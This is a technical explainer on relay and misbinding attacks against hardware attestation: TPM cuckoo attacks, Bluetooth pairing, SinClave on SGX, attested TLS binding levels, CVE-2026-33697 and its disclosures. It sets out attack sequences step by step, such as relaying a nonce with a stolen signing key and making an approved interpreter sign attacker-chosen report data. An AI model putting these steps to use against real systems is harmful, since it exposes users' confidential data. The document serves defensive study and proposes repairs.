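HwSaysOn(t, c) means that a secure, hardwired channel connects the user to TPM t in computer c, for example through a dedicated port. PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) means that person p says t is in c, so the user can get the TPM's public key from someone she trusts, perhaps the manufacturer. With either version, line 5 no longer follows from line 4, and the malware's report has no effect. Alice then has to reach A's own TPM, whose quote would reveal the malware.

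### Why disconnecting the computer is not enough

The malware on A gets its answers from M, so Alice could try to cut the connection between them. She could unplug the network cable, or her checking device could block the Ethernet socket and jam the wireless signal. She might not be able to cut the connection reliably, because it can be hard to tell whether an infected laptop's wireless is on.

Parno shows that the remedy is insufficient even when carried out perfectly, because the contradiction follows from axioms and assumptions that do not mention a network. The attacker only needs a source of answers that look like a TPM's, which Parno calls a "TPM oracle". An extracted key (form 3 of the attack) is enough, and researchers obtained such keys from Intel servers with WireTap and TEE.fail. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* lists putting the device in a Faraday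 cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, among the proposed remedies, and the same objection applies to it.

Disconnecting A from the network stops an attacker who has a genuine machine elsewhere but not that machine's key, but it requires someone to be next to A. A customer who checks a rented server over the internet cannot disconnect the server and still receive its answer.

### Misbinding

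Bluetooth pairing has a similar weakness. Suppose Alice wants to pair her phone with a tablet in front of her. Both screens show a six-digit code, and she confirms that the codes match. If malware controls the tablet's screen, it can show her the code from the attacker's own tablet in the next room. Alice confirms the match, and her phone now shares a key with the attacker's tablet. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* demonstrates such an attack with a full-screen app that imitates the pairing process.

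Cryptographers call this misbinding. At least one party is mistaken about who shares the key, though the attacker does not necessarily learn it. Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener described the problem in 1992, and internet protocols commonly prevent it by including the parties' identities in the cryptographic calculation. That does not work for Alice, because she knows the tablet only as the one she can touch, not by a name or serial number, and software cannot put that fact into a message. Even strong authentication of identifiers fails if the two sides do not know which identifier to expect.

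The researchers modeled this in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols. They gave each device an identity so that the model could record which devices the user intended to pair, but no message or cryptographic function could contain that identity. They then checked whether two devices, at least one of them intact, could complete a pairing that an honest user had not intended. ProVerif found five variants of the attack. In one, called "double misbinding", two honest users each try to pair an intact device with a compromised one, and the two intact devices end up paired with each other.

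The weakness in pairing is in the link between a physical device and a new session key, whereas a cuckoo attack exploits the missing link between a physical machine and its chip's long-term key. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* describes the practical harm in pairing as relatively small, partly because a newly paired device often has no earlier relationship with the user. It gives one harmful case, in which a user trying to wipe an infected device wipes a healthy one instead.

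### The root of trust identification problem

A root of trust is a small trusted component, such as a TPM, on which a device's other security guarantees depend. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* asks how a verifier can tell whether such a component is in a particular device. The verifier selects a physical device A, and some root of trust presents a public key pk. A solution has to meet two conditions:

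- **Completeness:** if A's root of trust issued pk, V accepts with probability 1 − negl(l).
- **Security:** if A's root of trust did not issue pk, V accepts with probability negl(l).

Here l is the security parameter, which the designer chooses, and negl(l) is at most 1/2^l. With l = 128, a wrong decision would have a probability of at most 1/2^128. Ordinary attestation can be complete, but it is not secure in this sense. V receives the same messages from an honest machine and from a perfect relay, so it accepts both with the same probability. That probability cannot be both close to 1, as completeness requires, and close to 0, as security requires.

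The paper gives the example of a confidential meeting where the host wants to check that the guests' phones are not recording. Each phone has a TEE that keeps a reliable log of microphone use. A guest can record the meeting and present the log from an accomplice's phone, whose microphone is off. The log is genuine, and the host cannot tell that it came from a different phone.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of adversary. An *evil-twin adversary* intercepts wireless messages between V and A and answers with another device. A need not contain malware, and connecting V to A by cable makes the attack much harder. A *cuckoo adversary* has malware on A, so the cable connects V to the malware, which forwards the challenge over another connection.

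Programming each root of trust to answer only challenges that arrive through its own cable port would not stop the attack. M would refuse a challenge that came over the network, but the attacker can connect an accomplice's device to M with the same kind of cable. The malware on A then sends V's challenge to that device, which passes it to M through the port. In general, if a challenge arrives through a machine's ordinary interface, another machine with equivalent interfaces can repeat it. The paper's own protocol therefore adds a person's fingerprint to the challenge. The hardwired channel in Parno's repaired axiom avoids the problem because it leads directly to the chip, and malware on A cannot intercept it.

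*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with a digital emblem proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would mark computers, such as a hospital's, as protected from cyberattack in war. A dishonest administrator could route an unprotected computer's traffic through a protected one, so that an opponent checking the connection would see a valid emblem. The attack would work even if a TEE on the protected computer signed a new statement for each connection. The paper points out that keys, IP addresses and host names are logical identifiers, which cannot by themselves pinpoint a physical device.

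### What would break the symmetry

V can distinguish an honest machine from a relay using information that differs between the two cases, such as a key. In a method called session binding, V requires the signed evidence to include a value that depends on the keys of its own connection. In a relay, V's connection ends in A, so honest software on M would not sign the value V expects. Salowey and Hanna recommended this for network admission in 2012, and required the trusted component to obtain the value itself and prove that it knew the value. With session binding, V knows that it is connected to the attested software, but not which physical machine runs it. This may be enough for a server that is about to send a secret over the connection, but Alice still needs to know whether she can safely type on A.

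With a physical channel to the chip in A, Alice can tell directly whether a signature comes from that chip. T is not connected to that channel, so T's signature cannot reach her through it.

A time limit on answers can detect a relay because forwarding adds delay. V needs to know quite precisely how long an honest answer takes. Otherwise, it will either reject honest machines or allow enough time for a relay. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker with an extracted key, because that attacker forwards nothing.

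V can also detect the relay if it knows beforehand which chip is in A, because the certificate will be for a different chip. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign its processor's unique identifier, so that V can compare this with the identifier in the evidence. An attacker cannot pass this check with a key extracted from another processor, because the manufacturer's certificate links the key to that processor. V cannot make the comparison with anonymous attestation, which is designed to hide which chip signed. As Parno notes about third-party certificates, the issuer must also first find out which chip is in which machine.

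## Does binding the evidence to a session key stop the relay?

Session binding stops a relay to an honest machine if three conditions hold, because the machine in the middle can then only forward ciphertext it cannot decrypt. Binding fails if the attacker has opened the responding machine or extracted its attestation key.

To bind the evidence to a session key, software inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It then requests a report with a hash of the public key in the report data field. The verifier sends its secret only over a channel that uses this key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential VMs, explains that a matching hash shows the verifier that the connection ends inside the attested VM. The report data normally has to include the verifier's nonce too. If the nonce and the hash don't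 fit into the field's 64 bytes, the software can write in the hash of a longer document that contains everything it commits to.

WhatsApp uses this method when a phone sends messages to an AI model on Meta's servers, for example to have them summarised. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a confidential VM generates a new key pair for each connection request. The report data contains a hash of the public key and a hash of a bundle that includes a nonce from the phone. The VM puts the report into a self-signed TLS certificate, so no outside authority vouches for the server's name. The phone checks that the certificate's key matches the hash in the report, checks the nonce, and verifies the report's signature chain up to AMD.

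### The relay with and without a key hash

Suppose V wants to send a secret to approved software, but the attacker controls A, the machine V reaches. M is an honest machine running the approved software. A's public key is pk_A, and the software on M has generated pk_M.

| Step | Evidence with a nonce | Evidence with a nonce and a key hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connection | V sets up a TLS connection with A, which uses pk_A | A forwards V's TLS messages to M, which answers with pk_M |
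| 2. Challenge | V sends the nonce n, and A forwards it to M | V sends n, and A forwards it to M |
| 3. Signing | M returns a report with n in the report data | M returns a report with H(pk_M ‖ n) in the report data |
| 4. Appraisal | The signature, measurements and nonce are correct | These are correct, and the hash matches the key on V's connection |
| 5. Release | V encrypts the secret with keys it shares with A | V encrypts the secret with keys it shares with M |
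| 6. Result | A decrypts the secret | A has ciphertext and can only pass it on to M |

In the nonce-only case, A can also forward V's request to the genuine service over a second connection and return the answer. V then gets the result it expected, with no sign that A has read the request. Sardar (2026) presented this relay at an IETF meeting that July, with an AI agent as the genuine machine.

With a key hash, A's best option is to forward the whole connection. If A uses pk_A, V computes H(pk_A ‖ n), sees that it doesn't match the value in the report and stops. If A presents pk_M as its own key, it cannot produce the signature that TLS requires, because the matching private key is inside M. A also cannot let M sign and then replace the key-exchange values with its own, because M's signature covers the original values. A can still delay or drop messages and observe their size and timing,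 like any router on the path.

### An early version for TPMs

*Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints*, an IBM report by Goldman, Perez and Sailer, described a relay attack in June 2006, two years before the cuckoo attack got its name and five months before Stumpf and colleagues described masquerading attacks. In the report, a compromised web server proves its own identity over SSL, the predecessor of TLS, but forwards the attestation challenge to a trusted server. The client cannot detect this even if it sends the challenge through the SSL connection.

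They proposed that each server measure its SSL public key or certificate into a PCR and the event log. If A forwarded the challenge to M, the quote would list M's key, and the client would notice that its connection used a different one.

This relies on M's software to record the right key. An attacker who feeds M's TPM false measurements could include the hash of A's key among them. Goldman and colleagues excluded only hardware attacks on the TPM, and this attack does not tamper with the chip. TEEs prevent this, because the processor measures the software itself and accepts report data only from inside the TEE.

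The three researchers also considered a thief who has copied the server's SSL private key. They proposed an additional certificate that ties the server's domain name to its TPM's attestation key. A thief with a different TPM would fail the check, so they concluded that the stolen key would be useless to him. However, he could forward the challenge to the original server, whose TPM would sign a log containing the stolen key's certificate, and every check would pass. To prevent this, the owner would have to replace the key and mark the old one as invalid. The paper describes a log entry that marks certificates as invalid, but for withdrawing those of virtual servers.

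### The private key must stay inside

Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, describe an attack on a common setup, in which a program in a confidential VM generates its TLS key at startup, obtains one report for it and gives that report to every client. An attacker who finds a bug that lets him read the program's memory can copy the private key, download the public report and set up his own server with both. New clients find that the report's signature is valid and its hash matches the server's key. SEV-SNP keeps the key from the cloud operator, but it does not protect a program from an exploit inside the same VM.

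A private key that comes from outside the TEE fails the condition from the start, because whoever supplied it may still have a copy. Sardar gives the example of keys that an operator installs at runtime.

A nonce prevents the thief from reusing an old report. But if the genuine machine still uses the stolen key, he can forward each client's nonce to it and receive a new report for that key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes this combination of theft and relay. The damage therefore depends on how long the genuine machine keeps using the key.

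WhatsApp's system originally had neither safeguard against replay. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch and wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that reports contained no timestamp or random value from the client. An attacker who compromised a TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys and used them indefinitely on a server anywhere. Meta responded by including a random value from the client's TLS handshake in every report. The VM now also generates a key for each request, so a stolen key matches only the report for that request.

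TLSLatch, the system that *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents, does without a separate attested key. It hashes the fresh public value that the server contributes to the TLS key exchange, which is different on every connection. The paper proves a bound for an attacker who has stolen the server's long-term certificate key but not the private half of this fresh value. If the secret is a random string of ℓ bits, the chance that V releases it and the attacker recovers it is at most

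2^−ℓ + negl(λ)

where λ is the security parameter and negl(λ) is negligibly small. The attacker can therefore do little better than guess. The proof assumes that nobody can forge evidence, that the protected software generates the fresh value and keeps its private half, that V checks its own handshake before sending anything, and that TLS itself is secure.

Kolga and Albers recommend a different protection for long-lived keys. AMD's processors divide a confidential VM into privilege levels, and a small module at the highest level can hold the private key. The program that serves clients can request signatures from the module but cannot read the key, so an exploit in that program cannot copy it. Kolga and Albers acknowledge that a compromised program can still request signatures. An attacker could use these to complete connections on his own server, but only while he controls the program.

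### The verifier must check its own connection

V has to hash the public key that its connection is using. If V instead hashed a copy of pk_M that arrived with the report, the hash would match even though the connection used pk_A, and A could read everything, as in the nonce-only case.

V also has to finish the comparison before it sends the secret. TLSLatch enforces this with a gate on the client, which holds back outgoing data during verification and drops it if the check fails. An optional batch mode removes the gate and verifies many connections together later. This adds less overhead per connection, but by the time a check fails, the client may already have sent its requests to the wrong endpoint.

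Many cloud services end the TLS connection at a gateway outside the TEE, so the gateway's key cannot match a report from the machine behind it. Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service therefore encrypts each request a second time, and only the protected machine can remove this inner layer. V must compare the report with the inner layer's key. According to a draft at the IETF (2026), evidence sent only inside the TLS handshake may also not be bound strongly enough to the data that follows.

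### The attested software must choose the key

The hash gives no protection if an attacker can choose the report data, even when the private key never leaks and V makes the right comparison. Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023) carried out such an attack on Intel's SGX in *SinClave*. SGX measures a program when it starts, but the program may load scripts, libraries and settings afterwards. A Python interpreter, for instance, has the same measurement whichever script it runs.

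The attacker in *SinClave* controls the cloud machine and can start the user's own approved interpreter with settings of his choice. He has it run a script that returns a report over any report data he sends. A second program, the impersonator, runs without TEE protection and deals with the verifier:

1. The impersonator generates a key pair and opens a TLS connection to the verifier.
2. The verifier asks for evidence that contains the hash of the impersonator's public key.
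3. The impersonator sends this hash to the script inside the TEE, which requests a report over it.
4. The verifier finds a valid signature, the expected measurement and the right key hash, and sends the user's configuration.
5. The impersonator decrypts the configuration, including the secrets in it.

In the notation of the two traces, M has signed H(pk_A), so V's comparison succeeds even though A can read the connection. The processor works as designed and no key leaks. M's software is "approved" only in that its measurement is on V's list.

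The attack worked on Python and Node.js programs under SCONE, a framework that runs existing software in SGX, and on Python programs under SGX-LKL, a similar framework. The configurations these systems hand over include the keys to the program's encrypted files or disk. For Python under SCONE, the attack took only 75 lines of code for the impersonator and 109 for the script and its helper module together.

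As a safeguard, SGX-LKL's protected program accepted its configuration only once, and only from the holder of a key that the user specified at the start. But the attacker, who controlled the machine, could start the program with his own key instead, and the measurement did not reveal the change.

Gregor and colleagues consider many other programs vulnerable, because web servers also load optional modules and several SGX frameworks let application code fill the report data freely. Confidential VMs have a similar weakness. According to Asad and colleagues, a typical SEV-SNP launch measurement covers the firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, kernel command line and initial processor state. The measurement leaves out disks that the VM mounts later and code that it downloads.

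Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system read environment variables, a kind of program setting, after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one to load a hostile library while the attestation report stayed valid. Meta now limits the characters these variables can contain and rejects dangerous variables.

Several programs inside one TEE can also share the same evidence. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which a developer licenses an AI model to a customer and releases the decryption key only to approved serving software. The customer's confidential VM starts many containers after launch, so their reports all have the same launch measurement. If the developer's server relied on that measurement alone, any container on the VM could obtain the key, so the company had to give each workload its own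 identity.

TLSLatch restricts what its reports can contain. The agent that requests them attests only to values it has observed on an active connection of its own VM, and it never accepts a key from a caller. It also checks that the connection still exists before it requests the report.

### Single-use enclaves

Having the protected program write in the report data that nobody has configured it yet does not solve the problem, because the attacker's script can write the same statement. Including the configuration in the measurement would reveal the change, but the configuration contains secrets that would then have to be in the program before attestation.

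SinClave instead gives each *enclave*, SGX's name for a protected program in memory, a measurement that the verifier accepts only once.

1. Before the enclave starts, the verifier issues a unique token.
2. The software that builds the enclave adds one page of memory, which contains the token and the verifier's cryptographic identity. SGX measures this page with the rest.
3. The enclave starts and requests its configuration from the verifier named in the page. It sends its report and the token.
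4. The verifier calculates the measurement that the approved software, this token and its own identity should produce. If the report matches, it sends the configuration and does not accept the token again.

An attacker who wants to supply his own configuration has to put his own identity in the page, which changes the measurement. If he leaves the real verifier's identity there, the enclave rejects his configuration, so he can't make the enclave produce reports for him before attestation.

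Fetching the extra page adds about 26 milliseconds to each start. In a test with a minimal program, attestation took 132 to 144 milliseconds with SinClave and 36 to 66 without it. On larger workloads, the overhead was 1.03 per cent for a simple Python application, 2.49 per cent for image classification and 13.2 per cent for PyTorch training. Gregor and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which understates the PyTorch figure. The verifier must also be reachable whenever an enclave starts, and it must hold the software's signing key because SGX requires a new signature for each new measurement. Gregor and colleagues propose the same approach for confidential VMs but measured it only on SGX.

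### When the attacker has broken the responding machine

Sakurai argues that once evidence includes session data such as the server's certificate, a relay can succeed only if the server's private key or the attestation key leaks. SinClave describes a counterexample, though Sakurai's analysis excludes leaks caused by bugs in the attested software. Even if the gap SinClave describes is closed, either key could still leak, and session binding does not prevent that.

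A broken responder (form 2 of the attack) gives the attacker the first kind, as TEE.fail did on AMD's processors. Fresh keys for each connection help little if he owns M and can read its memory every time. If he can also falsify the measurement, as with DDRop and Mior, his own software on M can generate the key pair, and the report will contain the public key alongside the measurement of the software V trusts.

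If A has an extracted attestation key (form 3), it can sign a report over H(pk_A ‖ n) itself. V's comparison then succeeds because A holds the private key matching pk_A.

Checking the firmware version does not necessarily help. AMD derives each version's signing key by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, so that older firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer versions. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's client trusted the version stated in the attestation report, and Meta changed the client to use the version in AMD's signed certificate. This detects old firmware that misstates its version. But an attacker with the Zen 3 root seed from *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* can calculate the key for every version, including one with a current certificate.

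A separate service credential makes the attack harder. If the server's certificate is self-signed, as in WhatsApp's system, an attacker can impersonate the service with one broken machine of an accepted type, unless the client makes further checks. If V also requires an ordinary certificate for the service's name, with its own private key, the attacker must obtain that key too. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* warns that several designs lose this advantage by using a single long-lived key for both purposes.

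### Which machine answered

The binding guarantees that the client is talking to a genuine machine, but not to a particular one. Kolga and Albers write "the genuine machine", but in the right-hand trace the attacker chose the machine.

The binding also protects only what V sends over the connection, and not, for example, a password that Alice types on A's keyboard.

If any copy of the approved software may receive a secret, the attacker's choice of machine does no harm while M is intact. But the attacker can choose a machine he has compromised. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) reports that the system's attestation was not bound to Meta's own machines. Someone with a copy of the VM's software and a compromised AMD server could therefore have read a user's messages if he redirected the phone's connection to that server. Meta has since added controls on which processors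 the system trusts, and it publishes the identities of authorised machines in an external log.

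## How did relay attacks succeed against attested TLS?

Attested TLS extends TLS so that an endpoint also uses attestation to prove what software it runs. Intel, several smaller companies and a group of IETF authors designed versions in which the evidence travels in the server's certificate or replaces it. Two formal analyses published in 2026 found attacks on these designs. A diversion attack connects the client to a different genuine server and requires no stolen key. In a relay attack, the client accepts one machine's evidence while sharing its keys with another. A relay also requires no stolen key if the evidence contains only a nonce, but against most of the affected products the attacker must first obtain the server's short-lived private key.

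### Three levels of keys in TLS 1.3

A TLS 1.3 connection begins with a handshake, in which a client V and a server S agree on keys.

1. V sends a message called ClientHello. It contains a random number and a fresh public value g^x, whose exponent x V keeps secret.
2. S replies with a ServerHello that contains its own fresh value g^y. Both ends can now compute g^xy, the *shared secret*. An eavesdropper who sees only g^x and g^y cannot.
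3. From g^xy and a hash of the two hello messages, both ends derive *handshake traffic keys*, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
4. S sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far (CertificateVerify) and a closing message (Finished).
5. From g^xy and a hash of everything up to that point, both ends derive *application traffic keys*. V sends its own Finished message and then encrypts its data with its application traffic key.

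The certificate's private key is used only for signing, so someone who steals it cannot decrypt a connection between V and S but can pose as S in a new one.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, treat the shared secret, the client's handshake traffic key and the client's application traffic key as levels 1, 2 and 3. Evidence is bound at a given level if the following always holds:

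Client(ev, k) ∧ Server(ev, k′) → k = k′

Here ev is a piece of evidence, k is the key of the client that accepted it, and k′ is the key of the server that produced it. In a relay, the client shares its key with the attacker, so k and k′ differ. Level 3 implies level 2, and level 2 implies level 1, because each later key depends on everything that went into the earlier one.

The application traffic key encrypts V's secret, so V needs level 3. Sardar and colleagues consider level 2 insufficient because the client's handshake traffic key encrypts only V's Finished message.

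### Diversion to another genuine server

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two designs with the protocol verifier ProVerif. The hardware signs the evidence before the handshake in Intel's RA-TLS, and during the handshake in an IETF draft on using attestation in TLS. In both designs, the server sends the evidence in place of the usual certificate and signs the handshake with a newly generated private key. The evidence contains a value that depends on the matching public key.

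The designs are meant to show V that the evidence is intact and fresh and that it belongs to the key that signed the handshake. But they replace the ordinary certificate, which would have shown V that the server is the one V asked for by name, so they lose that guarantee.

Suppose V wants to reach server S1, but an attacker on the network steers the connection to S2, which runs the same approved software on genuine hardware. S2 generates its own key and sends its own evidence. The signature, measurements and key hash are all correct, so V sends its data to S2. Session binding cannot detect the attack, because nobody has forwarded any evidence and V's session ends in the machine that produced it.

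Cocos AI is a platform for joint computation on confidential data. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs* that its client switched off the programming language's built-in certificate check because the server's certificate was self-signed or came from a private authority. The client relied on its own code to check the certificate and the evidence. It also replaced the server's name with its nonce in the field where TLS clients normally name the server they want.

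The harm from a diversion depends on S2. Sakurai concludes that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack. SC Media UK describes this case, in which the connection silently goes to a compromised machine. Sakurai's conclusion assumes that V trusts all instances with approved measurements equally. That assumption would not hold for a hospital that may send patient data only to a particular research centre.

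The researchers had presented the problem to the IETF a year earlier. In May 2025, Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues reported in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* that version 8 of the draft broke server authentication. One remedy is to keep the ordinary certificate and add attestation to it. V can then identify which organisation's key is at the other end, although an organisation may use the same key on many machines.

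### Seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake

For the second analysis, the researchers used a version of the draft that they had already repaired against the diversion attack, so that they could look only for relay attacks. The analysis covers attestation during the handshake, called intra-handshake or early attestation. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) compares this with signing the evidence earlier or later.

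| When the hardware signs | Example | Main change required | Attacks known in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Intel's RA-TLS | Deployment, including certificate authorities | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | The IETF draft; Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2 | The TLS protocol itself | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | A newer IETF draft known as "expat" | None in TLS or deployment | None |

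All three also require changes to the software that uses TLS.

The researchers tested seven values that a server could put in the report data. Some products use one of these values, and other values were only candidates for a standard. The results below come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that accompanies the paper.

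| | Value in the report data | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| 2 | Separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| 3 | Early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Server's public key | No | No | No |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | No | No | No |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
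| | The researchers' proposed repair | Yes | Yes | No |

Mechanisms 1 and 2 fail even against an attacker with no key, because V has connected to the attacker's machine, A, which can forward either nonce to a genuine machine, M. The TLS nonce is the random number in V's ClientHello, and A copies it into the ClientHello it sends to M.

Mechanisms 4 and 6 stop this simple relay unless A has M's private key, so the "No" entries in these rows assume that the key has leaked. Cocos AI used mechanism 6, as did a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group) and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems.

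The early exporter is a value that both ends compute from the ClientHello, which already contains g^x. If A sends M a ClientHello with its own public value, M attests to a different exporter value and V rejects the evidence. If A forwards V's ClientHello unchanged, M encrypts its evidence with a key that A cannot compute. But the handshake traffic key also depends on the ServerHello, which the early exporter does not cover, and the mechanisms that use this exporter reach only level 1.

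Earlier accounts of the results were harsher. Sardar (2026) wrote in a March email announcing them that all the mechanisms failed even at level 1. Miladinovic and colleagues repeated this claim about the implementations. The September table credits the three mechanisms with an early exporter, but none of the products named in the draft uses one.

The model covers connections in which only the server proves its identity and the two ends share no key beforehand. It also allows for weak hash functions and weak key exchanges, but according to Sardar and colleagues, the published advisories do not depend on these weaknesses.

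### A relay with a leaked key

The attack on Cocos AI shows what an attacker can do with a leaked key. It involves a client, the attacker's machine and a genuine confidential VM that runs the approved software. Up to version 0.8.2, the VM generated a new signing key for every connection.

1. **Hello (V to A).** V picks a 64-byte nonce n and sends it in its ClientHello, with its public value g^x.
2. **Second connection (A to M).** A opens its own TLS connection to M. It copies n into its ClientHello but uses a public value of its own.
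3. **Evidence (M to A).** M generates a signing key pair, hashes the public key together with n, and requests a report over the hash. It sends A a certificate that contains the report.
4. **Theft (from M).** The attacker obtains M's private signing key while V is still waiting.
5. **Handshake (A to V).** A answers V with a fresh public value of its own and M's certificate. It signs this handshake with the stolen key.
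6. **Appraisal (at V).** V finds a valid report, the expected measurements and the right hash of n and the public key. The handshake signature matches that public key.
7. **Release (V to A).** V encrypts its secret with a key that it shares with A.

The same evidence now belongs to two connections with two different shared secrets, which violates the condition for level 1. V has checked that M generated the signing key, but not that M took part in this key exchange.

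The attacker can read V's traffic because A carried out the key exchange with V. The stolen key only made V accept that exchange. Miladinovic and colleagues describe the attack in much the same way, but mistakenly say that the attacker decrypts the traffic with the stolen key.

Step 4 is the difficult one for the attacker because M generates a new key after it receives n. A key stolen earlier is useless, so the attacker must steal the new one before V stops waiting.

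*CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) is the official entry for this attack, CVE-2026-33697, in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, the attacker must first extract the key, which can be done through physical access to the server, side channels such as timing or power use, or transient execution attacks, which exploit traces of instructions that the processor carried out speculatively. The vulnerability affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. A redesign in version 0.7.0 did not remove it.

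### Binding after the handshake

The researchers proposed two repairs. The first keeps attestation in the handshake but adds to the CertificateVerify message a value that links the evidence to the messages exchanged so far. This reaches level 2.

Level 3 probably can't be achieved during the handshake. The application traffic key depends on a hash of all messages up to the server's Finished message, including the certificate that contains the evidence. If the evidence had to contain a value derived from that key, the server would need the key to produce the evidence and the evidence to compute the key. Sardar and colleagues write that level 3 "may not be possible" without additional assumptions.

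The second repair avoids the circularity by waiting until the handshake is over. Cocos AI adopted it in version 0.9.0, following the expat draft. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe the new exchange:

1. V and the server complete a normal TLS 1.3 handshake.
2. V sends a nonce n over the encrypted connection.
3. The protected software computes e = Exporter(label, n). A TLS exporter derives new values from the secrets of a connection, so only the two ends of that connection can compute e.
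4. The software requests a report over H(public key ‖ e) and sends it to V.
5. V computes e from its own end of the connection and compares the hashes.

Suppose the attacker A again has M's signing key and completes a handshake with V. A forwards n to M over its second connection. M computes e from the secrets of that second connection, so its report contains a different hash from the one V expects, and V rejects it. A knows the expected value, but the approved software on M will not attest to a value that a caller supplies.

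Even with this repair, an attacker who can read M's memory, as with DDRop or Mior, could copy the traffic keys, let V connect to M and decrypt everything that passes. Oina and Miladinovic therefore go too far when they write that an attacker would now have to break the TLS key exchange itself. An extracted attestation key also defeats this repair, as it does any session binding.

The company describes its new design as level 2, the highest level that attestation during the handshake can reach, although the design now sends the evidence after the handshake. In TLS 1.3, the exporter's secret depends on the same shared secret and messages as the application traffic key, which supports the view of Sardar and colleagues that attestation after the handshake can reach level 3.

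One drawback of attesting after the handshake is that a connection exists before V knows what is at the other end. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that the first application data would flow before attestation is complete. V therefore has to hold back its secret until it has checked the report. Sardar and colleagues suggest running the check immediately after the handshake if a client needs it only once. Their main argument against also attesting earlier is that it only adds complexity, since a client that wants to repeat the check during a long connection needs a way to attest after the handshake anyway.

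### The disclosure record

Sardar and colleagues list the following events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2025 | The researchers report the relay attack to a vendor, which acknowledges it on December 14 |
| January 11, 2026 | They inform the IETF |
| February 27 | Cocos AI acknowledges the attack publicly |
| March 23 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 |
| March 26 | CVE-2026-33697 appears with a severity of 7.5; the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists it too |
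| July 9–10 | Privasys, a maker of software for TEEs, acknowledges that the CVE applies to two of its TLS libraries |
| July 22 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept is in the archive, five days after a notice that relays work against it |
| July 23 | The authors of the original IETF draft withdraw version 10 |
| July 29 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast (7.4) |
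| August 16 | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories (9.1 each) |
| August 24 | Edgeless Systems publishes a second advisory (9.0–10.0) |
| September 3–6 | Privasys publishes seven advisories (6.3 to 7.4) and moves the two libraries to attestation after the handshake |

The draft counts fourteen published entries, but there are fewer separate flaws. Three entries, from Cocos AI, the CVE catalogue and ENISA, describe the same weakness in Cocos AI. Privasys's seven entries include several components that all fail to link the evidence to the session, one diversion attack, and one flaw in which a machine's state can change between the check and the use.

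The highest severity scores also belong to different problems. One of Cocos AI's August advisories concerns a verifier that could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data, which means it contained no nonce or key. The second concerns misbinding in its checks for Intel TDX. Edgeless Systems' most severe advisory concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted software images. Accepting empty report data or using an incomplete policy would be just as dangerous if the evidence arrived after the handshake.

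Meta's Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features, appears throughout the researchers' accounts, but none of the fourteen entries comes from Meta. Until early September, the draft listed the system under mechanism 1, the TLS nonce alone, under which anyone on the network path could carry out a relay without a key. A later version that month moved it to mechanism 6, citing an updated specification. Mechanism 6 matches Meta's description of the system. Under it, a relay would require the VM's private key for that one connection request. Sardar and colleagues still consider both Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable.

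Sardar also argued that the TLS nonce does not prove that evidence is fresh. This objection is weaker than the one about relays, because the client chooses a random number for each connection, which should prevent the reuse of old reports. Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack in its audit and, according to Sardar, confirmed that it had used no formal methods.

### How serious is a leak that has to happen first?

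Sardar and colleagues call attestation during the handshake harmful and urge developers to abandon it. They compare the CVE's score of 7.5 with those of other attacks on confidential computing, such as BadRAM (5.3) and Fabricked (5.9), and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. They also note that Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that exposed web servers' memory, scored 7.5.

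The scores don't support much of this. WireTap and TEE.fail both extracted attestation keys, but they have no scores in the comparison because Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope. Heartbleed worked over the internet against any vulnerable server, while the CVE entry for the Cocos AI attack classifies it as local, highly complex and requiring some existing privileges. In the same entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of March 27, 2026, and judged that attackers could not automate the attack but that its technical impact would be total.

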